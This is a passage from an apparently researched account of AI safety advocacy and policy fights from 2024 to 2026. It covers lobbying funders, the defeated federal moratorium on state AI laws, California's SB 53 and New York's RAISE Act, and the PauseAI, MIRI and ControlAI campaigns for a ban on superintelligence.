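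One funder told Green-Lowe that it considered how much good a law would do and how close it had come to passing. He could not see why this counted against the center, since its bill was unlikely to pass but would do a great deal of good. For example, if lobbying raised the chances of a bill worth 100 units of benefit from 1 percent to 1.5 percent, the lobbying would be worth half a unit. Raising the chances of a bill worth five units from 40 to 50 percent would be worth the same. Nobody can measure a half-percentage-point change in a bill's chances, so funders and advocates can easily disagree when they use this method.

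### The case against weak advocates

Funders had reasons other than bias to be cautious. Poor advocacy can make it harder for others to succeed, whereas poor research usually wastes only the grant.

One concern was access to congressional staff. Green-Lowe estimated that an ordinary staffer, who handles many subjects, has only 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. If so, one meeting with a weak group could use up all of that time. Williams thought that AI safety groups competed more with other causes than with each other, and that a good meeting could make a staffer want more meetings. Foster, for example, went on to attend other AI safety events. But he is a physicist who was already interested in the subject, and a staffer who is unimpressed by a first meeting may not agree to another.

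Advocates could also turn AI safety into a partisan issue. Williams considered this a serious danger and thought climate change might have become partisan because its advocates failed to build relationships with both parties. The center tried to avoid this by working with both Republican and Democratic offices. Williams added that AI was becoming a political issue anyway, and that keeping careful advocates out of Washington would not prevent it.

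The hardest objection to answer is that advocates might succeed in passing a bad law. Green-Lowe concentrated on Congress partly because it rarely repeals its laws, so a victory would last, but so would a mistake. Williams suggested that critics could ask for an expiration date or a requirement that Congress renew the law. Green-Lowe pointed out that the model bill let its administrator update the technical thresholds as AI changed. Such updates would help if a threshold became outdated, but not if the whole system of audits proved to be the wrong approach.

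Segerie replied to a similar argument, which he attributed to the policy writer Dean Ball, that acting too early could lock in the wrong rules. He thought the answer depended on how likely catastrophe is. If the chance of AI taking over is about even, he wrote, doing nothing is far more dangerous than passing a flawed law. His reasoning holds only if the law lowers the risk, because a law that raised it would do more damage the more dangerous AI was.

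No one Williams spoke to argued that the center had done more harm than good, but that alone would not have met Open Philanthropy's threshold for a grant.

### Funders' investments in AI companies

Some readers suspected another motive. One noted in the discussion of Green-Lowe's appeal that most large AI safety funders had invested in AI companies or had close ties to people who had. Such funders might prefer groups that would not slow AI down, which would make it harder for a group to raise money the more effectively it did so. The reader was not confident that this explained the center's difficulties.

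A reader of Williams's article pointed out that Moskovitz is an investor in Anthropic and that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president. The reader suggested that people generally want their own and their spouses' businesses to do well, and that this might influence their judgment without their noticing, but did not accuse either man of greed or insincerity.

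The best counterexample is Jaan Tallinn, an early Anthropic investor who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund. That fund supported the Center for AI Policy and groups that want to stop the development of more powerful AI. Open Philanthropy's staff had also publicly called for substantial regulation of frontier AI companies, and some of its grantees supported rules that nearly all of those companies opposed. Williams thought it more likely that some funders trusted the companies to behave responsibly and considered it too early to lobby for rules the companies did not want.

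Tallinn's grants show that an investor in Anthropic can fund its critics, but investments could still influence other people. Outsiders would find it hard to tell a subtle bias from the sincere trust that Williams described.

### Where donors turned next

After the closure, Williams knew of no group still developing a full federal bill against catastrophic risk. Some donors looked to groups with narrower aims. In *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors?* (October 2025), the AI safety researcher Zach Stein-Perlman recommended the AI Policy Network and the Secure AI Project, which works on state laws and co-sponsored California's SB 53. But he estimated, without showing a calculation, that some donations to politicians and political committees would do about five times as much good as donations to the best lobbying groups.

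## 2025: the defeat of a federal ban on state AI laws

Even after the veto of SB 1047, safety groups had a better chance of passing laws in the states than in Congress. In May 2025 House Republicans tried to impose a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. This was a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Preemption often replaces state rules with federal ones, but the moratorium included no replacement rules.

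### What the moratorium would have done

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a right-leaning think tank, had proposed the idea in 2024. Supporters argued that AI companies should not have to follow 50 sets of rules while Congress worked on a single set. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Print* (2025) would have barred states and localities from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems."

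The ban had two main exceptions. States could keep laws meant to make AI easier to deploy, and they could apply general laws to AI if those laws treated AI the same as other technology that did the same job. A state could still have used its ordinary fraud law against a company whose chatbot cheated customers, but not a law written specifically for chatbots. States could not have enforced a law like SB 1047, because it applied only to AI models. The ban also reached well beyond frontier AI. It covered "automated decision systems", which included software that used statistics to produce a score that materially influenced a human decision, so state rules on how employers rank job applicants were also at risk.

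The House passed the budget bill containing the moratorium on May 22, according to *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws*. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the bill and said two weeks later that she had not known the moratorium was in it.

Republicans used a budget bill because the Senate can pass one by a simple majority, with no filibuster. But the Senate's Byrd Rule keeps out provisions that are not mainly about the budget, so Senator Ted Cruz turned the ban into a condition on federal money. States would have to observe a "temporary pause" to qualify for additional funds from a $42 billion broadband program. Inside Privacy reported that the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, decided that this complied.

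| Version | Length | How it would bind states | Exemption for child safety and artists |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, May | 10 years | Directly | None by name |
| Senate, early June | 10 years | As a condition of broadband money | None by name |
| Senate, late June | 10 years | As a condition of a new $500 million fund | None by name |
| Blackburn–Cruz compromise, June 29 | 5 years | As a condition of the $500 million fund | Yes, unless a law burdened AI too heavily |

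Accounts differed on how much money a state would have risked by regulating AI. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that under the late June version, states that regulated AI would lose access only to the new $500 million. Encode AI (2025) argued that any state that accepted part of the new money would put its whole share of the $42 billion at risk. A state could in theory have kept its AI laws by refusing the money, but this would have been much easier for California than for a poor rural state.

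### The coalition against the moratorium

State officials objected first. On May 16, 40 attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Joins Bipartisan Coalition* (2025). Three days later, more than 140 organizations signed a letter led by Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, according to its *Tech Workers, Teachers, Artists Oppose AI Preemption Measure* (2025). Music and performers' groups, including the Recording Academy and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, wrote separately to the Senate.

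Encode worked mainly through child-safety groups. It led a letter with Common Sense Media, Fairplay and the Young People's Alliance. The letter had 77 signers on May 21 (Common Sense Media, 2025) and more than 140 by late June. The signers warned that the ban would block whistleblower protections and laws on sexualized AI companions. Encode had spent 2024 promoting a bill about mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks, but its argument to senators in 2025 was chiefly about children.

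Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) concentrated on state politicians, since Republicans among them could appeal to Republicans in Congress as fellow party members. On June 3, a group of 260 state legislators from all 50 states, made up of 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent, asked Congress to drop the ban. *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*, published by the Transparency Coalition, lists the organizers as ARI, Encode, Common Sense, Mothers Against Media Addiction and the Transparency Coalition itself. ARI also helped assemble a coalition of more than 130 advocacy groups and collect 25,000 petitions. MacKenzie writes in *Senate Votes Down AI Law Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill* that ARI held a press conference for Republican state lawmakers in the last week of June.

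ARI did not oppose all preemption. Its president, Brad Carson, said there was room to debate overriding "a targeted set of state AI laws" if Congress passed a federal framework (quoted in MacKenzie, *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*). This position left ARI able to bargain later and made its objection to this ban easier for business-friendly legislators to accept.

Much of the opposition was independent of AI safety groups. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, wrote that they supported the president's bill but not a provision that took away their power to protect citizens. The right-leaning Heritage Foundation and the left-leaning Center for American Progress also opposed the ban. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, criticized it in The New York Times, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*.

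### The compromise and the 99–1 vote

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had been among the ban's best-known critics. Tennessee, the home of country music, protects performers against AI imitations of their voices through its ELVIS Act. On June 28 she publicly shared the letter that Encode had helped to lead. The next day she made a deal with Cruz to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt laws on child safety and on people's names, voices and likenesses. According to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, she also bargained because she thought the deal would make Cruz more likely to advance her bill on children's online safety.

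At 9:55 that evening the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group, published *The AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025), an analysis of the new text. Arnold and Bullock concluded that the deal probably failed to protect the laws Blackburn cared about. The text listed those laws as exempt, but only if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. The ELVIS Act is aimed almost entirely at AI imitations, so nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies, and a court could find that it failed this test. Arnold and Bullock conceded that other readings were possible, but expected companies to sue either way.

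R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* defended the deal, presenting the new language as a clarification that only added examples to the general laws already exempt. By Monday, however, advocacy groups were taking LawAI's argument to Senate leaders. ARI called the burden test a loophole that would catch "even the ELVIS Act," and a coalition of more than 130 groups made the same point at greater length. Both statements appear in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*.

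Two allies of President Trump started their own campaign that morning. Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer, told Steve Bannon, host of the *War Room* podcast, that the compromise was worse than the original. They spent hours on air attacking it as "AI amnesty." According to Nguyen's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, Davis later said that 3,000 listeners had contacted their senators 9,000 times. Bannon called Blackburn to promise his audience's support if she abandoned the deal, and Davis urged Trump's team to keep the president quiet.

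Blackburn withdrew from the deal at about eight that evening. An hour later she filed an amendment to remove the moratorium entirely, with Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, as co-sponsor. Trump never made the supportive statement lobbyists expected. At about four in the morning on July 1, the Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1. Even Cruz voted for it, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against it. The rest of the bill passed, and Trump signed it on July 4.

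### How much credit the safety groups deserve

The fight was closer than the margin suggests. By Nguyen's count, the Democrats plus Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul came to 50 votes. A tied amendment fails, so Susan Collins of Maine provided the vote that made a majority. Most other Republicans changed sides once the moratorium was probably already lost. An explanation of the defeat therefore has to account for a handful of Republican votes, above all Blackburn's.

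Republican staffers and conservative technology lobbyists told Nguyen that Bannon and Davis were entirely responsible. Jason Van Beek, who runs government affairs at the Future of Life Institute, agreed that the two men's account was basically right. His view carries some weight because he was crediting people outside his own movement. But Blackburn's office disputed that Bannon had persuaded her. AP also emphasized conservatives but described a campaign of several weeks by governors, state lawmakers and think tanks. The Markup (2025) reported that Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America credited a much wider range of groups, from the Teamsters to the National Association of Evangelicals.

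Encode's letter can't have decided Blackburn's vote by itself, since she agreed to the compromise a day after sharing it. LawAI's analysis is more likely to have done so, because it gave her a reason to back out that concerned her own state's law. She said in her statement that the provision could let technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives." But the phone calls came on the same day, and nobody outside her office can separate their effect from that of the analysis. The safety groups probably helped most in the preceding weeks, when they organized Republican state lawmakers who gave senators a respectable reason to break with their leaders. Bannon and Davis then made it politically risky for senators to stay with those leaders.

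LawAI's role also shows that research and lobbying are hard to separate. Publishing its analysis did not legally count as lobbying, but the analysis mattered because lawyers who understood the legislative text could respond within hours and groups with access to the Senate could deliver the response.

Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, gave safety groups "a lot of credit" but called the result more a victory for opponents of big technology companies than for AI safety. It bet that a ban limited to laws like SB 1047 would have passed. Blackburn's behavior supports this, because she accepted a ban once she believed it spared laws protecting children and artists. But some other opponents might still have opposed a narrower ban. The governors objected to losing state powers, and Greene complained that nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years, a worry close to the safety groups'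 own.

### The defense bill and the executive order

Supporters tried again in November 2025, when Trump asked Congress to block state AI laws and suggested using the annual defense bill, which Congress always passes. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, led the effort. Meta, OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz had argued for a federal standard that would override state laws, according to Insurance Journal's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Some drafts would have added narrow federal rules, which addressed one objection to the summer's version.

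The same kinds of opponents returned. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025) announced a letter to congressional leaders, and Demand Progress gathered more than 250 organizations to oppose the ban. According to MacKenzie's *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, ARI publicized another letter, from over 290 state lawmakers, and ran a website that tracked the ban's critics. On December 2, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for the measure. Carson credited the coalition for the ban's defeat. But members of the armed services committees in both chambers had also resisted adding it, and they had an obvious reason to protect a bill they needed to pass.

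On December 11 Trump signed an executive order instead. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so this one relied on lawsuits, federal money and agency rules. According to the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it directed:

- the attorney general to set up a task force within 30 days to challenge state AI laws in court
- the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days, and to deny the states concerned some of their remaining broadband money
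- other agencies to consider attaching similar conditions to their grants
- the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override state ones
- White House advisers to draft a preemption law for Congress

The fourth item mattered most to safety groups, since the laws they had just won in the states were mainly about reporting and disclosure. The order also said the draft law should not override state protections for children. This was a concession to the summer's coalition, but it could also divide the coalition, because child-safety groups could get what they wanted from such a law while the rules on catastrophic risk disappeared. Congress took up preemption again in 2026.

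### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53 became law on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project helped Scott Wiener shape SB 53 and lobbied for it in Sacramento. The first two groups had also sponsored SB 1047. The Secure AI Project's founders include Nick Beckstead, a former program officer at Open Philanthropy.

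The law sets its strictest requirements for developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and report on each new frontier model when they release it. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Developers must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which outsiders would otherwise know little about. The law protects employees who work on these risks if they report them.

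SB 53 does not let the state stop a company from releasing a model. Wiener also dropped a requirement for outside audits, which a July draft would have introduced in 2030. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it. The law's main change was to let the attorney general enforce a leading company's safety plan, which had until then been a voluntary promise. But the company still writes the plan itself, and a $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of a covered company's yearly revenue.

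New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was tougher when the legislature passed it in June. Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, a former software engineer who later ran for Congress, sponsored the bill. Encode and the Secure AI Project supported it, while the Software and Information Industry Association, a trade group, urged lawmakers to withdraw it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after Trump's order, but only once legislators had agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53.

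| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed in June | RAISE Act after Hochul's changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Revenue above $500 million | More than $100 million spent on computing for training | Revenue above $500 million |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
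| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The most important loss was the ban on releasing models that were too dangerous, which would have let New York punish a company even if it had followed its own plan. Hochul's amendments kept the 72-hour deadline, which is stricter than California's, and created an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. The law takes effect in January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

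Both laws are much weaker than the licensing that safety groups requested in 2023, but they are binding, and the groups had won no binding rules in Congress. The House version of the moratorium would have prevented both states from enforcing these laws until 2035.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

In August 2025, while California was still debating SB 53, a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena from OpenAI to the home of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel. Elon Musk was suing OpenAI over its plan to restructure as a for-profit company, and Encode had filed a brief supporting his attempt to block the plan. OpenAI wanted Encode's communications with Musk and documents about SB 53. Calvin made the demand public in October and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate critics of its lobbying.

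Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had chosen to enter the case, and that OpenAI was entitled to ask who was funding organizations that took Musk's side. Calvin said Musk had not funded Encode. Musk had, however, given money to the Future of Life Institute in its early years, and the institute later supported Encode. This indirect link makes questions about funding understandable, but it does little to explain why OpenAI needed records about a California bill. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on mission alignment, wrote publicly that the subpoenas did not "seem great."

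NBC News found that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits. One was the Midas Project, a small watchdog group that had taken no part in the lawsuit. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said the subpoena had made it hard to get insurance. Legal bills and lost insurance can seriously threaten a group with a few employees, even if it never has to hand over a document.

### The charge of regulatory capture

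The White House's main target was Anthropic. On October 14 Sacks accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means companies bend regulation to serve their own interests. Sacks also called Anthropic "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was damaging startups. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

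Amodei published a longer rebuttal a week later, and the investor Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys," Fortune (2025) reported. Hoffman is not neutral, because his firm has invested in Anthropic. Amodei had a better answer in SB 53 itself, which places its main duties on companies with over $500 million in revenue and so covers Anthropic but not startups. A fast-growing rival would eventually become subject to those duties, but by then it could easily afford to publish a safety plan. Anthropic also cannot be responsible for most state AI laws, many of which deal with deepfakes, discrimination or children.

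A draft of Trump's order leaked on November 20, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025). The draft extended the charge beyond one company, blaming "a fear-based regulatory capture strategy" for laws like California's and describing SB 53 as resting on a "purely speculative suspicion" of catastrophe. The order Trump signed three weeks later left out both passages and criticized only one state law by name, Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination.

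## Public campaigns to pause or ban frontier AI, 2023–2026

The laws that safety groups won in California and New York in 2025 let companies keep building more capable AI, as long as they disclosed how they managed the risks. Other groups wanted development to stop. They thought private persuasion was too slow or timid, so they organized protests, wrote for the general public, or asked legislators to say openly that AI might cause human extinction.

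### PauseAI

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in 2023, soon after the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in an open letter. PauseAI wants an international treaty that would stop companies from training the most advanced models until people can reliably control them. Its volunteers run local groups in several countries, hold protests, and write to or meet with their representatives.

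The protests began small. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, said that people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting," according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* The protests have since grown, at least in London. More than 300 people marched there in February 2026, and CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* reported that about 1,000 marched to Downing Street on November 21. Anadolu Ajansı's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* put the November crowd in the hundreds. PauseAI called the November march its largest rally so far. Pro-Palestinian marches in the same city have drawn more than 300,000 people.

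PauseAI also campaigns for smaller measures than a pause when they are achievable. In August 2025 its British branch published a letter in which 60 parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking an international safety pledge. The company had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without details of its safety tests.

PauseAI does not let members break the law, and other activists wanted protests that were harder to ignore. Michael Trazzi, frustrated by a short PauseAI protest he attended, went on a week-long hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices. He later organized Stop the AI Race, a March 2026 protest in San Francisco that asked AI executives to commit to a pause if all their competitors did the same. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* put the turnout at between a few dozen and a couple hundred.

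### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute turns to the public

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) spent most of its first two decades on technical research into how to make advanced AI pursue the goals people intend. By early 2024 its leaders had concluded that this research was very unlikely to succeed in time. They made policy and public communication their priorities, aiming to persuade governments to halt frontier AI development worldwide.

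This was a large change for people who had long considered public persuasion a distraction. They had some reason to be wary of publicity. Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* spread the idea that AI might cause extinction, but it also helped inspire the founding of OpenAI.

In September 2025 MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that companies cannot choose an AI system's goals because they train the system rather than design it piece by piece. They believe a superintelligence with goals even slightly different from ours would be able to kill us and would have no reason to keep us alive. They therefore call for an international ban.

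Soares toured to promote the book and spoke at the San Francisco protest. In February 2026 he and Yudkowsky met with Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices, and seven months later Sanders introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. The timing is consistent with MIRI having influenced him, but Sanders had other reasons to take on AI companies, since he has spent his career opposing the political power of billionaires.

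### ControlAI's briefings in Parliament

In the fall of 2024, staff at ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants to prevent superintelligence, began writing to British parliamentarians they did not know, offering private briefings on the risk of extinction. At the end of a briefing, they asked the politician to publicly support a short statement. They hoped that each name would make it easier for the next politician to sign.

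*What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by García Martínez, the ControlAI staff member who gave the briefings, describes how the group gained supporters. The first ten or so were the hardest to get because nobody wanted to go first. The number then grew in proportion to the number of briefings until it reached 40 or 50, when supporters began introducing their colleagues. Staffers and members of Parliament (MPs) had warned ControlAI that no one would sign anything containing the word "extinction." By February 2026, García Martínez had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 to politicians in person and the rest to their staff, and more than 100 politicians had signed.

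lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* brings the count to May 5, 2026, with 125 supporters and more than 160 meetings. About three full-time staff did the work. Of the supporters, 93 sat in the House of Commons or the House of Lords, in nearly equal numbers, and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

ControlAI reported in May 2025 that one in three of the lawmakers it met had signed. A year later the rate was about 48.5 percent, excluding politicians who signed without a meeting or before their meeting began. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatures, so more than 40 of the 125 supporters probably signed some other way. *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*, a post from ControlAI's side, mentions 112 supporters alongside "+150" briefings, which makes the briefings look more persuasive than they were. Politicians who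 accept an invitation to discuss extinction are also probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the invitation.

Legislators who sign ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* agree to have their name and face on its website, but they do not promise to vote for any bill. The statement notes that scientists and AI executives have called extinction risk a global priority, and warns that superintelligence would endanger national and global security. It asks the government to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems," but does not mention a pause or a ban. García Martínez writes that ControlAI raised the case for a ban later, as politicians came to understand the issue better. ControlAI's Canadian statement, however, asks for a ban from the start.

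Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who helps lead the campaign, told Fortune that success would mean recognizing superintelligence as a security threat and making "serious and significant investment in U.K. sovereign AI capabilities" (Ahmed, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, 2026). The two goals are compatible if the money goes to specialized systems, for instance in medicine. Otherwise, it might help Britain join the race that ControlAI wants to stop.

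lgonza compared the campaign with eight others in Britain and concluded that it was among the fastest. A campaign for a climate and nature bill, for example, had gained about 45 parliamentarians a year, while ControlAI gained 125 in sixteen months. The comparison has an acknowledged conflict of interest, because the people who made it belong to a community that some of ControlAI's staff founded. It also depends on whom one counts. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on leaving the European Union, won 87 MPs in a year, and ControlAI had only about 46. But the People's Pledge had a sympathetic press and an issue that voters already knew well.

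ControlAI also had much better access to ordinary legislators than to ministers, who control most of what becomes law. lgonza counted at least 530 meetings between ministers and AI companies or their supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI.

### From public support to proposed bans

The campaigns first had to turn support into debates and bills. In January 2026 the House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence, and one peer urged the government to prevent its development in the UK, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026). In March, Labour MP Alex Sobel and a cross-party group proposed an amendment that ControlAI had helped draft. It would let a minister order data centers or AI systems to shut down in an emergency.

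On September 8 Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban the development and use of superintelligence. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* explains that violators could face large fines or prison, and that the government would have to seek a worldwide ban. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham asking him to back the bill, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Their letter is better evidence of support for a ban than the 125 signatures, because they explicitly asked for one.

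The UK government refused to back a ban on superintelligent AI, though it was exploring narrower measures, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). Bills like Sobel's very rarely become law without the government's help, but Sobel argued that his would at least force ministers to confront the threat.

Burnham took up part of the message. On November 30 he said that humans must always keep control of AI and that he would make AI safety a priority when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out his proposal for an international agreement on human control, openness about risks, independent checks, and keeping AI away from people who would misuse it. The September letter had also called on him to use the G20 presidency, but to pursue a treaty against superintelligence.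 Burnham had just spoken with the government's AI Security Institute and the heads of two AI companies, and recent cyberattacks had alarmed ministers, so ControlAI does not deserve all the credit.

In other countries, the campaigns had gained attention and some political support but had not produced a law. ControlAI's work in Canada led to parliamentary hearings, according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026). In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced their bill to ban artificial superintelligence, which several employees of AI companies endorsed. Cappelletti (2026) wrote in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress.

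### How a ban differs from a transparency law

A transparency law tells companies how to behave while they build more capable systems. A ban limits what they may build at all.

| Law or proposal | What a frontier AI company could still do |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Release any model, if it publishes a safety plan and follows it |
| Center for AI Policy's model bill | Release a model after an outside audit, unless a federal office blocks it |
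| PauseAI's treaty | Use existing models, but train no more advanced ones until people can control them |
| Sobel's bill | Build AI short of superintelligence, with controls on work leading toward it |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Resume advanced development once safety rules exist, and release models with federal approval, but never build superintelligence |

A transparency law can be useful to people who disagree about how dangerous AI is, since its reports may help settle the question. A ban makes sense only if superintelligence is so dangerous and hard to control that its benefits are not worth the risk. A ban in one country could also favor countries with lower safety standards, as Muehlhauser had warned regulation might. That is why PauseAI wants a treaty and Sobel's bill would require the government to seek one. Britain depends heavily on American and Chinese models, so a British ban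 alone would prevent little.

Transparency laws and bans can also support each other. A government could not enforce a ban without knowing who was training large models and what those models could do. SB 53's reports on internal models would supply some of that information. Like the groups that wanted transparency laws, PauseAI opposed the proposed 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, which threatened both kinds of law.

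The groups differ most over how to treat the AI companies. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which helped the bill's supporters argue that it was reasonable. Felix de Simone, an organizing director at PauseAI US, objects to treating some companies as "good guys" because he thinks they are all in the same race. A group with this view can accept a transparency law such as SB 53 as a first step, but it will be wary of any law that makes the race look safe.

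### Anton Leicht's argument against a movement

In September 2025, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht published *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, the most detailed case against these campaigns from someone who shares many of the campaigners' worries. He expected a popular movement to damage both the public support and the expert credibility that AI safety already had.

He argues first that the policies that would reduce the risk keep changing as companies find new ways to build AI. If a movement had formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or around a fixed limit on computing power, its demand would already be unworkable. Experts can drop an outdated proposal in a week, but members of a movement have committed themselves to the proposal and may see a change as betrayal. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could see whether deaths were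 falling, but nobody can see whether the risk of extinction is falling. Modest policies such as whistleblower protection are easier to adjust, but people rarely protest for them.

To grow, the movement would therefore have to attract people who care about jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies. Those causes are larger and easier to explain, and Leicht expected them to take over the movement. Politicians could then satisfy it by passing a popular AI law that did nothing to prevent catastrophe.

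Organizing would also make public support less convincing. A legislator who hears from 5,000 angry voters cares less about their votes than about the many other people who may feel the same. If the legislator learns that a funded group recruited them, their complaints are no longer much evidence of what anyone else thinks. Leicht thought the calls against the moratorium had worked because they looked spontaneous. PauseAI had taken part, but he considered its role too small for supporters of the moratorium to exploit.

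Finally, Leicht feared that protesters could damage the reputation of the experts who negotiate with officials. Most people know little about AI safety, so one badly behaved protester could shape their view of the whole field, whose reputation Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud had already hurt. Policy groups would find it hard to distance themselves from protest groups that shared their donors. He advised funders to avoid movement-building and instead support groups with narrower constituencies, such as Encode, which had combined youth advocacy with child protection.

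### The replies, and what happened in 2026

De Simone responds to the problem of changing policies by asking for one thing. PauseAI US welcomes people with any worry about AI as long as they support a pause, which he says is broadly popular. Campaigners can just as easily keep asking for a ban on superintelligence, however AI is trained. This resembles the campaign to leave the European Union, which Leicht himself cited as a movement that held together around a single demand. But officials would still have to decide which systems to stop, and those technical rules would go out of date as quickly as any others.

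Others want the movement to take up concerns with wider appeal. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that the constituencies that organize will shape the result. He expects protests about jobs, surveillance and children to draw far more people than protests about extinction. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, thinks advocates have to "take side roads" through such concerns. In a 2025 poll by Seismic, extinction ranked last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group, which supports McCoy and Sherman's view. The result also supports Leicht's fear, because extinction may be the first issue that members with these priorities give up.

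In November 2026, PauseAI held a march in London that focused on frontier AI. Two weeks later, Extinction Rebellion and Pull The Plug held one there with a much broader agenda. Pull The Plug's invitation, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, listed copyright, surveillance, discrimination and environmental damage, but not human extinction. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) put attendance at around 1,000 for PauseAI's march and in the hundreds for the broader one. The broader agenda did not draw a larger crowd, though the organizers, publicity and weather also differed.

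In the United States, Stop the AI Race joined nurses, climate groups and the Women's March as a partner in a national walkout on October 20 to "freeze AI." According to Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, the organizers wanted the public rather than technology executives to decide AI's future. Even with such a broad coalition, they also quoted a warning that AI could kill everyone.

Leicht was right that opponents would call the protests artificial. In September 2026, Eastman's *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (2026), published on the conservative blog Legal Insurrection, mocked several of the protests. But avoiding protest had not protected the safety groups from the charge. Politico had written about billionaire-funded "AI doomsayers" in early 2024, when the groups were mostly hiring lobbyists.

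### Whether radical groups help moderate ones

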